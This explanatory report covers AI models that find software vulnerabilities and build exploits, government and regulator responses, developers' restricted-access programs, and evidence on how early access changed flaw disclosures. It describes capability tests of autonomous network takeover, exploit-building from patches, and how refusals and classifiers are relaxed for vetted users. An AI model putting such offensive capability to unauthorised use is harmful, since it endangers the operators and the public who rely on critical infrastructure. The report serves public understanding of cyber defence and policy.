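# How governments and regulators respond when AI finds flaws in critical infrastructure

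## Software flaws, who fixes them and what AI changed

Banks, power grids, waterworks, hospitals and government offices all run on software, and software of any size contains mistakes. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake that lets someone do what the system should forbid, such as reading private files, crashing a machine or taking it over. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. Governments call a system critical infrastructure if its failure would harm public safety, the economy or national security. Flaws in critical infrastructure are a public concern even though private companies write most of the code and run much of the equipment.

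Finding a serious flaw used to take a skilled researcher weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that could find flaws and build exploits with little human help. Models from its competitor OpenAI soon came close to matching it, and later ones went well past it. Governments have responded with measures ranging from testing models before release to putting pressure on banks. What these measures can achieve depends on a slow process that long predates the models, in which somebody finds a flaw, somebody else fixes it, and many people install the fix.

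### From discovery to installed patch

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) traces a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, to the way it handles acknowledgements. Computers send data over the internet in numbered pieces, and the receiving machine can acknowledge a range of numbers at once. OpenBSD checked that the end of the range was plausible but not the start, so an attacker could send a start value about two billion places away from the real one. At that distance, the subtraction OpenBSD used to compare positions overflowed, and the same number came out as both below one marker and above another, which should be impossible. The system then deleted the only entry in a list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. Anyone able to reach the machine over the network could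 crash it this way repeatedly.

From 1998 until the discovery, any attacker who noticed the error could have used it, because no patch existed. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers are already using when it becomes publicly known. (Anthropic uses the word more loosely, for any flaw the software's developers did not know about.) *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites figures showing that even after defenders detect a zero-day attack, the flaw stays unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34.

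A well-meaning person who finds a flaw first usually follows coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor privately, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing. The vendor, or the volunteers who maintain a free program, must first validate the report, since many reports are wrong or trivial. Then they write a patch, a change that removes the vulnerability. During this period, secrecy protects users only as long as nobody else finds the same flaw, which security researchers call rediscovery. The vendor has no way of knowing whether this has happened.

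Publication usually brings a CVE record, the public entry for a disclosed vulnerability. Mosk says the record carries a standard identifier, a date, the affected vendors, a measure of severity and usually the finder's name. Defenders need this information to know what to install. Attackers can use it too, but the patch is often more useful to them. In a technique known as patch diffing, which Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, they compare the program before and after the update, see which lines changed, and work back to the mistake those changes correct. Once the patch is released, every machine without it is exposed to anyone who can do the comparison.

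For years, comparing patched and unpatched software to find the flaw was slow, specialised work, which gave defenders time to install the patch. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 known flaws.

Many operators need that month because they have to install a patch separately on every affected machine, and some of those machines can't easily be switched off. Even automatic updates take time. Firefox updates itself, but the fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied were visible in Mozilla's public source code for a median of 19 days before they were released to users. Microsoft's Autopatch service for companies typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a company's devices and forces a restart only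 on day 11. Industrial controllers and medical devices are much harder to patch, because they often have fixed maintenance windows, firmware that only the manufacturer can change, or contracts that require them to stay running. Much of this equipment also dates from a time when designers gave little thought to security, as an official of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, pointed out in an interview with BCS, the British computing society.

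Shared components make flaws harder to fix. V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, is also part of Microsoft's Edge, the server software Node.js and the Workers service of the network company Cloudflare, as The Decoder noted in its coverage of one AI test. A flaw in V8 may therefore affect all of them. V8's maintainers can write a single patch, but each product's maker has to include it in a new release, and each customer has to install that release. An operator may not even know that its equipment contains the component.

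### The public bodies involved

In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns operators about flaws under attack and can order civilian federal agencies to patch. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the bodies that take security reports about anyone's systems. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers electronic intelligence and also protects the government's most sensitive networks. In that second role it issues public warnings, such as the one about AI and encryption mentioned in CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* (2026). The Treasury leads the federal government's dealings with the financial sector on security. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, also supervises many banks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models independently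 of the companies that make them.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, publishes guidance and helps victims of serious attacks. In the year to August 2026 it received 1,831 reports and intervened in 337, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* (2026). The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The tests are meant to give ministers what the UK government, in an open letter to business leaders, called an independently verified assessment of what the models can do.

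Advice from the NCSC carries more weight when a regulator backs it. Natalie Black of Ofcom, the British communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services that Ofcom expected them to follow the NCSC's advice on frontier AI and would contact them to review their progress. Bank supervisors have more direct power, because they examine individual banks and can require changes at a particular one, whereas a body that only writes rules has to address all banks at once.

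### What Mythos Preview does

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic used a simple method to search for flaws. The model first rates each file in a program's source code from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5. The researchers put the program and its source code on an isolated machine with no internet connection and give the model a paragraph of instructions asking it to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model work in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy reads the code for possible flaws, runs the program to test them, adds debugging output if needed, and repeats. It then either states that it found nothing or produces a report with steps to reproduce the problem and a trial exploit. A final copy of the model reads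 the report and judges whether the bug is real and important enough to pursue.

Anthropic hired security contractors to check the model's reports before sending them to maintainers. In the first 198 reports, the contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but this figure means little because nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

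The model also turned flaws into exploits far more often than its predecessor. Given flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times, while Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for any of this; the ability came with general improvement in writing code and working unsupervised. Other developers were pursuing the same improvement, so there was little reason to expect Anthropic to be the only one with such a model for long.

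### What independent testers found

These are a developer's results for its own product. AISI ran its own tests, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) broadly supports the developer's results. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, which no model could complete before April 2025.

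Such exercises test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion combines dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that a model has to take over in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Only weeks earlier, no public model could finish a simulation of this kind. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding from March that the best public models completed a little more than half of a realistic enterprise attack, at about £65 an attempt. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps; Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. But the network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended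 networks once inside them. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, although it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part and never properly reached the industrial part.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that a retest within about a month produced different results, with 6 of 10 on The Last Ones and 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower. Part of the explanation is that some early evaluations used an internal checkpoint that was clearly weaker than the version Anthropic gave to its partners in April, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). This also helps explain why OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished slightly ahead of Mythos Preview, 71.4% to 68.6%, in a later AISI comparison on expert exercises, reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber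 evaluation* (2026). Epoch AI argues that several of the tests used for such comparisons were either run on the weaker version or too easy by then to separate the two models.

ExploitBench, a harder test from Carnegie Mellon University, does separate the models. It gives a model descriptions of 41 real flaws in V8 and scores how far it gets on a scale of 16 capabilities, the highest of which is running any code. The Decoder reported that in the original run, with occasional human hints, Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two. Anthropic ran the Claude models for that comparison itself and the ExploitBench team checked the transcripts, so CAISI's separate figures are a useful check. According to Mosk, CAISI found that Mythos Preview achieved 57.2% of the attack goals, GPT-5.5 40.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time, 38.1%.

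All of this evidence measures how well models build exploits for flaws somebody has already described. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also a leap in finding flaws. Epoch AI put the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (with a margin of error of 3 to 13 months), but its tests mostly measured exploit-building, and it could find no good test of discovery. Companies with access disclosed a far larger number of serious flaws that spring, but they were also spending far more money on looking for them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners over their code when they tried Mythos Preview, which added one minor flaw and four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the older tools. Curl is a single project with unusually clean code, but its experience is probably the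 best evidence that some of the jump in discoveries came from effort and not from the model.

The distinction matters for infrastructure because once a patch is out, nobody needs to discover the flaw. Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, with no internet access and no description of the flaws beyond a component name and a severity rating. It built working exploits for eight, the first in just under an hour. They also gave it 21 patches to the core of Windows, with only compiled code to work from, and it built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control, for about $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues also work for Anthropic, and they tested only the Firefox engine, not the whole browser. A real attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But slow operators used to have a month or more before an exploit appeared because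 few people had the expertise to build one, and much of that expertise now costs a few thousand dollars.

### Where the strongest models stand in late 2026

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a frontier model could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than that trend predicted. In July, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the strongest closed models were finishing The Last Ones six or seven times in ten. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better on The Last Ones in AISI's tests than Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

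AISI needed a harder test, so it built Zero Energy, a simulated company with commercial research to protect. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separately administered sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on the machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Most importantly, AISI did not plant a route through it. The models started with a network connection and no login, and had to recover the stored password data of the research section's administrator. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had done so in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.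 GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The result needs some discounting because the test conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, as it does to measure a model's maximum capability. No security team was watching the network, and AISI had turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models pose as machines already inside the network, so the test shows much more about what they can do after a break-in than about whether they can break in. However, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network, so the mistake can't account for the whole result. The NCSC also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports.

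Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He still told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to take offline any old system they cannot scan, patch or monitor. Taking such a system offline is close to impossible for a water company whose pumps run on it.

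Real attacks have so far been less inventive than the laboratory tests. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The weaknesses involved were not new, but the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper.

### A private discovery and a public exposure

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it had reports of thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, and Carlini and colleagues could not responsibly publish the rest. For some, they published hashes, short fingerprints that would later let outsiders confirm what the company had known and when. A hospital's security officer who read the announcement would have learned that the danger was real, but not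 whether the hospital's own machines were affected.

Anthropic, which knew of the flaws, also decided whom to tell and which organisations could use the model to look for more, through a restricted-access program called Project Glasswing. It had made neither the faulty software nor the equipment that runs it. Vendors have to write the patches, and operators everywhere, including many that had never dealt with an AI developer, have to install them. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that models find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If so, wider warnings don't solve it by themselves, because a warning that reaches every operator also reaches attackers, and most of the flaws Anthropic knew of in April had no patch yet.

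## How developers decide who may use the models

The companies that had written the faulty software were best placed to fix the flaws Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic therefore let a small group of them use the model on their own code while everyone else waited for access. In a restricted-access program like this, a developer lets only vetted organisations use a model, or a version of it with fewer restrictions.

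Developers offer versions with fewer restrictions because the safeguards on ordinary versions often block defenders' work. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and also run classifiers, which are separate filters that block suspicious requests. A security team checking whether a flaw is serious and a criminal planning a break-in may both ask for a working exploit, and the developer can't tell them apart from the request alone. In a restricted-access program, the developer checks the user instead, then switches off some of the safeguards and monitors what the user does.

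### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with twelve named launch partners, including itself. The others were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic did not name them, though Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* mentions the Pentagon as a member.

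Anthropic picked the members itself, apparently for their reach. Mosk points out that the launch partners are among the largest makers of the operating systems, browsers, cloud services and network equipment on which other firms depend, so one repair at Microsoft or Cisco can protect many machines. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) recall in *Beyond Glasswing* that a year earlier they had proposed small coalitions between AI developers and "keystone defenders" such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. All three became launch partners.

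Anthropic promised members up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to organisations that work on open-source security. The credits would pay for roughly 5,000 searches the size of the one Anthropic ran on OpenBSD. Once the credits run out, members pay $25 per million tokens they send to the model and $125 per million it produces (a token is a fragment of text, usually shorter than a word).

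At first members could say little about any of this because they had signed confidentiality agreements, which, according to Tech Brew, they had asked for themselves. In May Anthropic loosened the terms. Quartz (2026) reported that members could now disclose that they belonged to the program and share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry bodies and the public, provided they followed the usual norms of responsible disclosure. Each member decides whether to share, so a hospital that runs a member's software has no right under these terms to be told what the member found in it.

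On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a broader group than the first, with better representation of power, water, health care, communications and hardware. It also gives the closest thing to a selection criterion that Anthropic published for the program: a successful attack on a member's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but Anthropic did not list the requirements in the announcement and again withheld the organisations' names.

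In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It could not release the model to everyone, because neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. But growing from about 50 members to about 200 had taken two months, and choosing members one at a time was too slow to reach hundreds of thousands.

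Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that Mythos 5 was available through Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests patches. Anthropic also promised to let more people apply for direct access.

### The Cyber Verification Program

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its older Cyber Verification Program, which had let vetted security teams use the less cyber-capable Opus and Sonnet models with fewer safeguards. The combined program has three tiers. They all include the same models, among them Mythos 5.2, but differ in how many of the cyber safeguards Anthropic relaxes.

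Defense Access, the widest tier, covers investigating intrusions, analysing malicious software, and checking whether reported flaws are real. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) opens it to security teams, infrastructure operators, maintainers of open-source software, independent researchers, and bug bounty hunters, who are paid for finding flaws in other companies' products. Individuals need a paid subscription and a government identity document, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details and declare that they use multi-factor authentication and that they replace their programs' login keys at least every seven days. Anthropic will tighten both requirements from 15 December. It aims to decide these applications within two days.

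Red Team Access also permits authorised attacks. A red team attacks an organisation's systems, with the organisation's permission, to find weaknesses. In this tier, red teams may use the models to develop exploits and offensive tools. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each. They must run background checks on staff, use devices they control and restrict outgoing network traffic.

Applicants must also prove that attacking systems is their legitimate work. An in-house team has to document its employer's security program, name its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves every test beforehand. It must also show certificates, published work or a redacted report from an earlier test. A specialist testing firm needs only one credential in its own name, such as a recent credit on a CVE record. A capable front company could earn that credit by finding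 and reporting a single flaw. Anthropic does not promise to approve everyone who meets the requirements, but because they are this easy to meet, it relies heavily on detecting misuse after admission.

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank payment networks. It has the fewest restrictions and a limit of 25 users per organisation. An applicant must show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only the Defense tier. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application together with the US government and sets no target date for a decision. The published rules do not identify the agency involved or specify who makes the final decision if it and Anthropic disagree.

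Anthropic said in October that existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier and keep their current models without going through this review. So a company that Anthropic privately picked in April because its software is widely used now has the loosest permissions, while a newcomer must justify its access to Anthropic and the government.

Anthropic bans some uses in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage. To enforce the rules, it normally requires members to let it retain their data, and people review requests that its automated systems flag. But organisations that were already exempt from data retention for its strongest models can keep that exemption for internal work, so Anthropic has no records of that work to review later.

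Members may use the model on their own organisation's code and systems. They may also use it to find and report flaws in other companies' products, if they do so independently and not for a client. Anthropic must separately approve each service that a member offers to customers. In an approved managed service, the member's staff operate the model, and the customer receives a finished report or patch but doesn't prompt the model or see its raw output.

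### OpenAI's and Google's programs

OpenAI offered broader access from the start. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April, OpenAI was expanding the program to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). OpenAI said it would use objective criteria, such as identity verification, to decide who got more capable tools. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that attackers were already doing harm with mid-range models, and that limiting the best models to a few approved partners would hold defenders back.

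In August OpenAI introduced two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with fewer safeguards for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced offensive requests. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. Removing the outside filters made almost no difference because the model itself still refused. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%.

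Blue no longer reduces the safeguards on OpenAI's newest models. Under the rules in force at the end of November, Blue users get GPT-6.2 Astra with its standard safeguards, and only Red users get it with reduced ones. The more specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. Individuals cannot apply for Red, but Anthropic's Defense tier gives approved individuals a version of the company's latest Mythos model with some safeguards relaxed. In April OpenAI was clearly the more open of the two companies, but for a researcher working alone that is no longer obvious. Nobody has published a test of how much Blue and Defense each unlock, so a closer comparison isn't possible.

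OpenAI's contract puts much of the risk on the customer. False information on the application is a material breach, and a customer that suspects unauthorised use must report it immediately. If a use that breaks the rules harms a third party, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the liability limits in the ordinary service agreement don't apply. OpenAI exempts government bodies that cannot legally accept that clause. It also offers a government version, but only for approved public missions, so a defence contractor can't use it to protect its own offices.

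In July, Google released a cyber model to governments and trusted partners, who could use it only inside CodeMender, the company's agent for finding and patching flaws. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told The Hacker News that this made it easy to permit defensive functions and disable others (*Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI*, 2026). In September, Google launched the Fairwind Program. According to Business Today's *Google introduces Fairwind programme to strengthen cyber defence*, it had more than 650 partners, including government agencies and organisations in health care, telecommunications, energy and finance.

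Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each applicant's security history and ethical record. Partners may give access only to internal security teams, must track what those employees do, and may not pass that access on. Google has also begun using the program as the first stage of its general releases. Kovacs reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026) that members got Gemini 4 Argon first, without the usual guardrails. Four weeks later, vetted defenders also got Gemini 4 Carbon first, according to Kovacs' *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (2026).

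### Who is left out

Firms based in China or Russia, such as Huawei, Lenovo, Yandex and Kaspersky, could not join Glasswing. Mosk traces this to Anthropic's general terms, which already excluded both countries. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the exclusion to companies majority-owned from such places, wherever they operate. Mosk compares the effect to an export control set by a private company. The argument for the exclusion is that a government could force a firm under its authority to hand over its access, and Anthropic lists that risk among its reasons for refusing applicants. But the exclusion also puts people outside China and Russia at risk, because flaws in Lenovo's computers or Huawei's network equipment endanger anyone who uses them.

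Glasswing also excluded independent researchers, who find many of the flaws that vendors fix. Mosk notes that they had to work with public models while the vendors' own teams searched the same code with Mythos Preview. OpenAI accepted individuals from the start, and Anthropic has offered them Defense Access since October. Neither company lets them use the tiers in which the models will develop exploits. This can put them at a disadvantage, because vendors are more likely to take a report seriously if it comes with a demonstration.

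Small operators face mostly practical obstacles. A town's waterworks fails a test of whether an attack could affect 100 million people, and it rarely employs anyone who could supervise the model if access were granted. Ee and Kraprayoon list hospitals, utilities and port authorities among the organisations that hold sensitive data or run critical systems but have long spent too little on security. They argue that such organisations need ready-made tools and engineers to install them far more than they need access to the model.

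The developers have partly accepted this. OpenAI had planned since April to reach smaller infrastructure providers through intermediaries. In September it committed $1 billion, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services. Anthropic's managed services could also help a small operator, if it can pay a security firm to run one.

### Who should choose the members

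The best argument for letting developers choose is that they can act quickly. Mosk reports that launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, before the public knew the model existed. A government could hardly have run an open application process without revealing the model. Anthropic also knew more than any outsider about what the model could do and where its safeguards were weak. A developer can watch how members use a model, change the safeguards within days and cut off a member that breaks the rules.

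These advantages were greatest in the first weeks. The programs have since become an ongoing way to distribute a security tool, which makes it harder to justify deciding in private who gets it. Ee and Kraprayoon support managed access because it gains time, but they warn that it makes developers' claims difficult to verify and divides organisations into those with access and those without. Most of Glasswing's roughly 200 members are unnamed, so outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic chose well, and an operator can't always find out whether its suppliers are members.

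The complaint about missing criteria is less justified now than it was in October. A penetration-testing firm can now read what evidence Anthropic wants and how long the decision should take. Other criteria are still vague. For example, OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which could favor almost any well-known applicant.

Applicants who think a refusal was wrong have little recourse. An earlier version of Anthropic's rules had an "Appeals" section, where Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake. Under the current rules, a rejected applicant may reapply to Anthropic after seven days. Neither Anthropic's rules nor OpenAI's provide for an outside reviewer. A rejected applicant can try a rival developer, but so can an attacker with forged papers, who needs only one of the three companies to be careless.

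All three companies also have commercial interests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were Glasswing launch partners, and each also offered Mythos Preview to members through its cloud service. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products in competition with firms that had no early access. An organisation joins Fairwind by contacting its Google Cloud account team. HaystackID, a data services company, noted in its newsletter that Glasswing's June expansion came one day after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The timing doesn't show why Anthropic chose those 150 organisations, but a long list of important users is valuable to a company about to go public.

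Even a developer with no interest in sales would have reason to prefer large, familiar organisations to small ones that may need the help more. The developer takes the blame if a member misuses the model, but if it turns away a regional hospital and criminals later break into the hospital's systems, hardly anyone will connect the two.

Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the company should not be the sole judge of who gets its tools and what the priorities are, as Gold reported in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (2026). She said OpenAI would take guidance from the White House. OpenAI's contract nevertheless lets the company suspend any customer "in its sole discretion" and without a refund.

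Anthropic's program is the only one whose rules give a government a formal part in choosing private members, and only in the Specialized tier. That government is the United States, so a European grid operator that wants to test its own network with the least restricted version of Mythos must satisfy the US government as well as Anthropic. The operator's own government has no stated role in the decision.

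## What restricted access achieved and where it falls short

Anthropic gave software makers early access to Mythos Preview so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The benefit depends on how many flaws the software makers fixed, how long attackers went without such a model, and whether operators installed the patches in that time.

### The reported totals

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, gives the first figures. In about a month, Anthropic and roughly 50 other organisations found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several members told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier release with Claude Opus 4.6.

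The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported that members had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic had found another 5,500 by October by scanning open-source software itself. More than 33,000 of these flaws, about a quarter, had so far been rated high or critical.

The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of a limited number of members, and Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher. That estimate may be right, but it assumes a great deal about members who didn't take part, and the heaviest users probably had the most to report.

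Anthropic has published more detail about its own open-source scan. By May, the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. Reviewers agreed with the model's severity ratings less often than in its first 198 reports, when contractors agreed 89% of the time. Anthropic gave no such breakdown for the members' 10,000. If the members also relied on the model's ratings, the number of serious flaws may have been closer to 6,000.

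In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust numbers it would not support with details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws. It has also posted hashes on a public dashboard so that outsiders can check some of its claims about its own scans, but they have no similar way to check what members wrote in a survey.

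### What the public records show

CVE records are a better source because they cover firms with and without access in the same way. Mosk compared the 13 firms known to have had early access (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. Using a method called difference-in-differences, Mosk measured how much each group's monthly disclosures changed between the six months before the April launch and the six months after it, and took the gap between the two changes as the effect of access. This works only if, without access, both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same proportional rate. Mosk found no sign that the groups were already diverging before the members got the model, and found no effect when repeating the test with a false launch date one year earlier.

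The members' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 more flaws per firm each month on top of the earlier 29. The estimate is imprecise because it covers only 13 firms, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 240%. High-impact flaws rose the most, to about two and a half times their earlier level. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as those that a crash can confirm. The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, so the companies were not just clearing out old reports.

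Members also fixed flaws as quickly as before. Mosk used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to vendors and records the dates of each report and fix. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package other developers' code for their users, still shipped fixes for flaws in members' software after a median of one day.

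However, these measures include only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed. Across the 13 firms, the extra disclosures come to about 470 a month, compared with the 10,000 serious flaws that members reported in the first month. Some of the missing flaws were probably in companies' internal systems, where flaws often get no CVE record, and many others were waiting for a patch.

The 120% probably overstates what Mythos Preview itself contributed. The Chinese firms had been barred from every Anthropic model, while members could also use Opus 4.6, released in February. When Mosk separated the two models, the increase associated with Mythos Preview fell to about 63%. Mosk also compared the members with 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe, and found an increase of only about 40%. That comparison ends in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June, so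 it would miss any effect that appeared later.

Individual researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, yet the number of flaws they found in members' products rose from about 11 to about 33 per firm each month. Better public models are the most likely reason. The strongest evidence that access had an effect is the increase in flaws found by members' own security teams, from about 4 to 32 per firm each month.

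### Where the outside researchers went

A vendor that searches its own code with a stronger model leaves fewer flaws for bug bounty hunters, who earn money only for flaws they find first. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on members' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers with no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China and were no more likely to stop working.

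Outside reports to the members still rose overall because newcomers more than made up for the drop. The shift is also small per person. Among researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on members' code, it amounts to about one fewer flaw every two years, and part of it may continue an earlier decline. The shift is still good for companies outside the program, because skilled people moved toward code that the model had not yet examined.

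### Why a smaller share of exploited flaws does not mean fewer attacks

After the launch, the share of the members' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. That is about two thirds of the 1.4% share before the launch. More disclosures could have helped attackers instead, because they learn from every patch.

This could happen with little or no drop in attacks. Suppose a company discloses 100 flaws and attackers exploit 1.4 of them on average. If the company then discloses 220 and attackers still exploit 1.4, the share exploited falls from 1.4% to 0.64%. Extra disclosures alone would therefore lower the share by 0.76 points, and the difference between that and Mosk's 0.9 is well within the margin of error.

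The counts fit this explanation. Both before and after the launch, the members together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Attackers evidently had not been using most of the newly found flaws, and they didn't start using them in large numbers after publication. A lack of tools doesn't explain this, because the number of members' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the large firms outside China. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the flaws with the best return.

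Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive and does not claim that access prevented attacks. Before the launch, attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used that summer, and the members together had only about four a month, so even a large reduction would be hard to detect this early. The data rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate rise. The comparison with Chinese firms is also weak evidence here, because only eight of their flaws were known to have been exploited within three months. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products appears a median of 175 days after publication, while evidence of attacks on the members' products usually appears by the day of publication.

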